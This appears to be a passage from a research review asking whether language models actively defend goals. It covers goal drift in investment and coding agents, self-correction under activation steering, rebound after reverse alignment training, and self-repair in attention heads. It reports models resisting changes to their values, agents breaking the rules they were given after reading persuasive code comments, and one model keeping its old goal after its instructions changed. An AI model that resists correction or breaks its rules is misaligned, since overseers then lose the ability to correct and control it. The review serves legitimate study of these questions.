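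A model can appear to defend a goal when it is only copying earlier behaviour. In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers edited its instructions to say that it should minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. Since the same model had also picked up GPT-4o-mini's drift, a simpler explanation than goal defence is that it tends to continue whatever its context shows, much as a large crocodile stays warm because it cools slowly. GPT-5.1 did the opposite in both tests, correcting a displaced portfolio and following the new instructions when the goal changed.

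That is what we would expect if GPT-5.1 were using its instructions as a reference signal, and it is the best evidence of active correction among these investment experiments. But it doesn't show a set point, because both goals call for a portfolio entirely of one kind of stock. Nobody can push the portfolio past that target, and a maximizer would behave the same way. With an instruction to keep 60 per cent of the money in low-emission stocks, experimenters could push the portfolio in both directions. Counting sales as well as holdings would give a separate measure of effort.

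Menon and colleagues found much better recovery in a second simulation, where agents had to rank hospital patients by whether they had insurance. Some of that recovery may have been passive, because patients left the queue at most steps and took any ranking errors with them. The researchers think recovery was better mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

### Pushing in both directions

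Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one pair of experiments, the rule favoured efficiency over security in the first and the reverse in the second. The code comments contained arguments against the rule, except in baseline runs, which left these comments out. Each experiment had ten runs.

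Comments often led the agents to break a rule in favour of one value but not the opposing one. When GPT-5 mini had to favour efficiency, comments about security led it to break the rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. When the rule favoured security, comments about efficiency had little effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly broke its rule in response to comments in favour of privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern in the privacy experiment, where it broke a rule that protected users' data.

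An agent that defended security as a set point would produce a lopsided result like this, but so would one that simply preferred more security. The result could also arise if the comments on one side pushed harder than those on the other. One comment in favour of privacy warned of major fines, while one against security checks was a "quick tip" about speed. The comments on each side varied in severity, but without a common scale, we can't check whether the two sets were equally strong.

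Counting broken rules also doesn't measure effort. In the baseline runs for one pair of rules, an automatic check of the code found violations that a second check, for deliberate choices, did not. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule. An experimenter could test for active defence by starting the agent in insecure code and recording how much extra work it does to fix it, then repeating the test with code that has more security checks than it needs.

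### Self-correction under steering

The clearest case of a model counteracting a sustained disturbance comes from *activation steering*, in which an experimenter adds a fixed pattern to a network's activations while it produces text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. With the steering still on, it then said it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly correct explanation of probability.

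Such recoveries were rare. Another language model divided each answer into attempts and scored them for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8 per cent. Four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Gemma 2, recovered in less than 1 per cent. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering. These figures exclude any recovery that a model makes without mentioning it in its answer.

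The study comes closer than the others to measuring effort, because it counts restarts separately from relevance. After training on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but a given restart was no more likely to improve the answer. Counting only restarts would have overestimated how well the model could correct itself.

To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in the matched comparison. So the off-topic text alone can cause a restart, without the model detecting the steering itself. This is still feedback, because the model can correct its answer by reading what it has already written.

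Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain. Every word the model writes about probability makes the next one more likely to be about probability too, which could passively keep the answer on topic. The researchers tested this by giving the steered model on-topic text as long as the corrected part of the answer and scoring what it wrote next.

| Text scored, with steering on | Relevance (out of 100) |
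|---|---|
| Answer with no on-topic text supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of supplied on-topic text | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might be evidence of active resistance, but some of it could come from selection. All 447 restarts in the comparison had improved the answer, whereas the continuations in the second row were not selected for improvement. A fairer comparison would include failed restarts.

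McKenzie and colleagues also switched off 26 internal features associated with the difference between on-topic and off-topic answers. The rate of successful recovery fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while switching off random features of similar strength left it at about 4 per cent. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it still occurs without them.

Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text too repetitive or incoherent for the model to recover, which resembles saturation. The evidence favours active compensation in a small share of answers from one model. The experiments only pushed answers away from the topic, so they can't show a set point that the model defends against deviations in both directions.

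### Why rebound after retraining may be passive

Other researchers have disturbed the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues train language models to behave well and then train them on data that encourages the opposite. They report *resistance*, a tendency to keep the behaviour learned in the original training on a huge body of text, and *rebound*, a faster return to that behaviour in models with more alignment training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises their explanation as a restoring force that comes from the much larger volume of original training data. It adds that larger models rebound more strongly.

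The words "resistance" and "restoring force" suggest active defence, but a passive system can rebound too. Suppose we describe a model's behaviour with a number that is 0 after the original training. Light alignment training moves one copy to 5, and heavier training moves another to 10. If each step of reverse training removes a tenth of the distance to 0, the first step moves the lightly trained copy by 0.5 and the heavily trained copy by 1. The second rebounds faster only because it has farther to go, just as a deeper lake drains faster. (In this simple model, the heavily trained copy never falls below the other. If a real one did, we would need a further explanation.)

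A model's weights change only when someone trains it, so an aligned model left alone doesn't return to its original behaviour. The reverse training causes the return, just as going back to an old diet brings back a dieter's old body weight whether or not the body defends that weight.

One finding about effort is that the training loss, a measure of how badly a model fits its training data, was lower when the researchers reversed alignment than when they produced it. This shows that reversing alignment is easier for the trainer, but it doesn't show that the model actively restores its earlier behaviour. A better test would train the model towards a third behaviour, unrelated to alignment or its reversal. If the old behaviour came back more than this training and ordinary forgetting could explain, that would strengthen the case for a restoring force, though the force could still be passive.

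To find active compensation, researchers would have to look for actions the model takes in response to the training. Arike and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which language models, without being told to, sometimes acted to prevent changes to their values. Such actions could count as active compensation, but a change in the weights under reverse training does not.

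### Self-repair without a defended outcome

Networks can also compensate for damage while computing a single word. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model (which combines information from different words), another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without *dropout*, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might make it better at coping with damage.

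*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads, the smaller units within these layers, in the model Pythia-1B. The researchers ran the model on a million tokens of text and measured each head on the tokens where it had the most direct influence. Many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair, but it was incomplete.

When someone removes a component of a network, another part may change its output, and the result then moves less than expected. This looks like the behaviour of a defended set point, but it can happen without one. Suppose two heads each add 4 points to the network's score for the right word, and a later layer subtracts half of the total it receives. The final score is 4. If a researcher disables one head, the later layer receives 4 points instead of 8 and subtracts 2 instead of 4, so the final score is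 2. The score falls by only 2 points although the disabled head contributed 4, so the network appears to have repaired half of the damage.

The later layer in this example works like the leak in the tank, which removes less water when the level is lower. Real networks may do something similar, since *The Hydra Effect* also describes late layers that reduce the score of the most likely word. These layers respond to input from earlier layers, and while the network calculates a single word, information can't travel back from the final score to correct it.

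A researcher could confirm this by lowering the word's score after the last layer that compensates. Nothing in the calculation of that word should then restore the score, just as a feedforward loop in a cell can't restore the level of an output that starts to break down faster. Self-correction under steering differs because it involves feedback through the words the model has already written.
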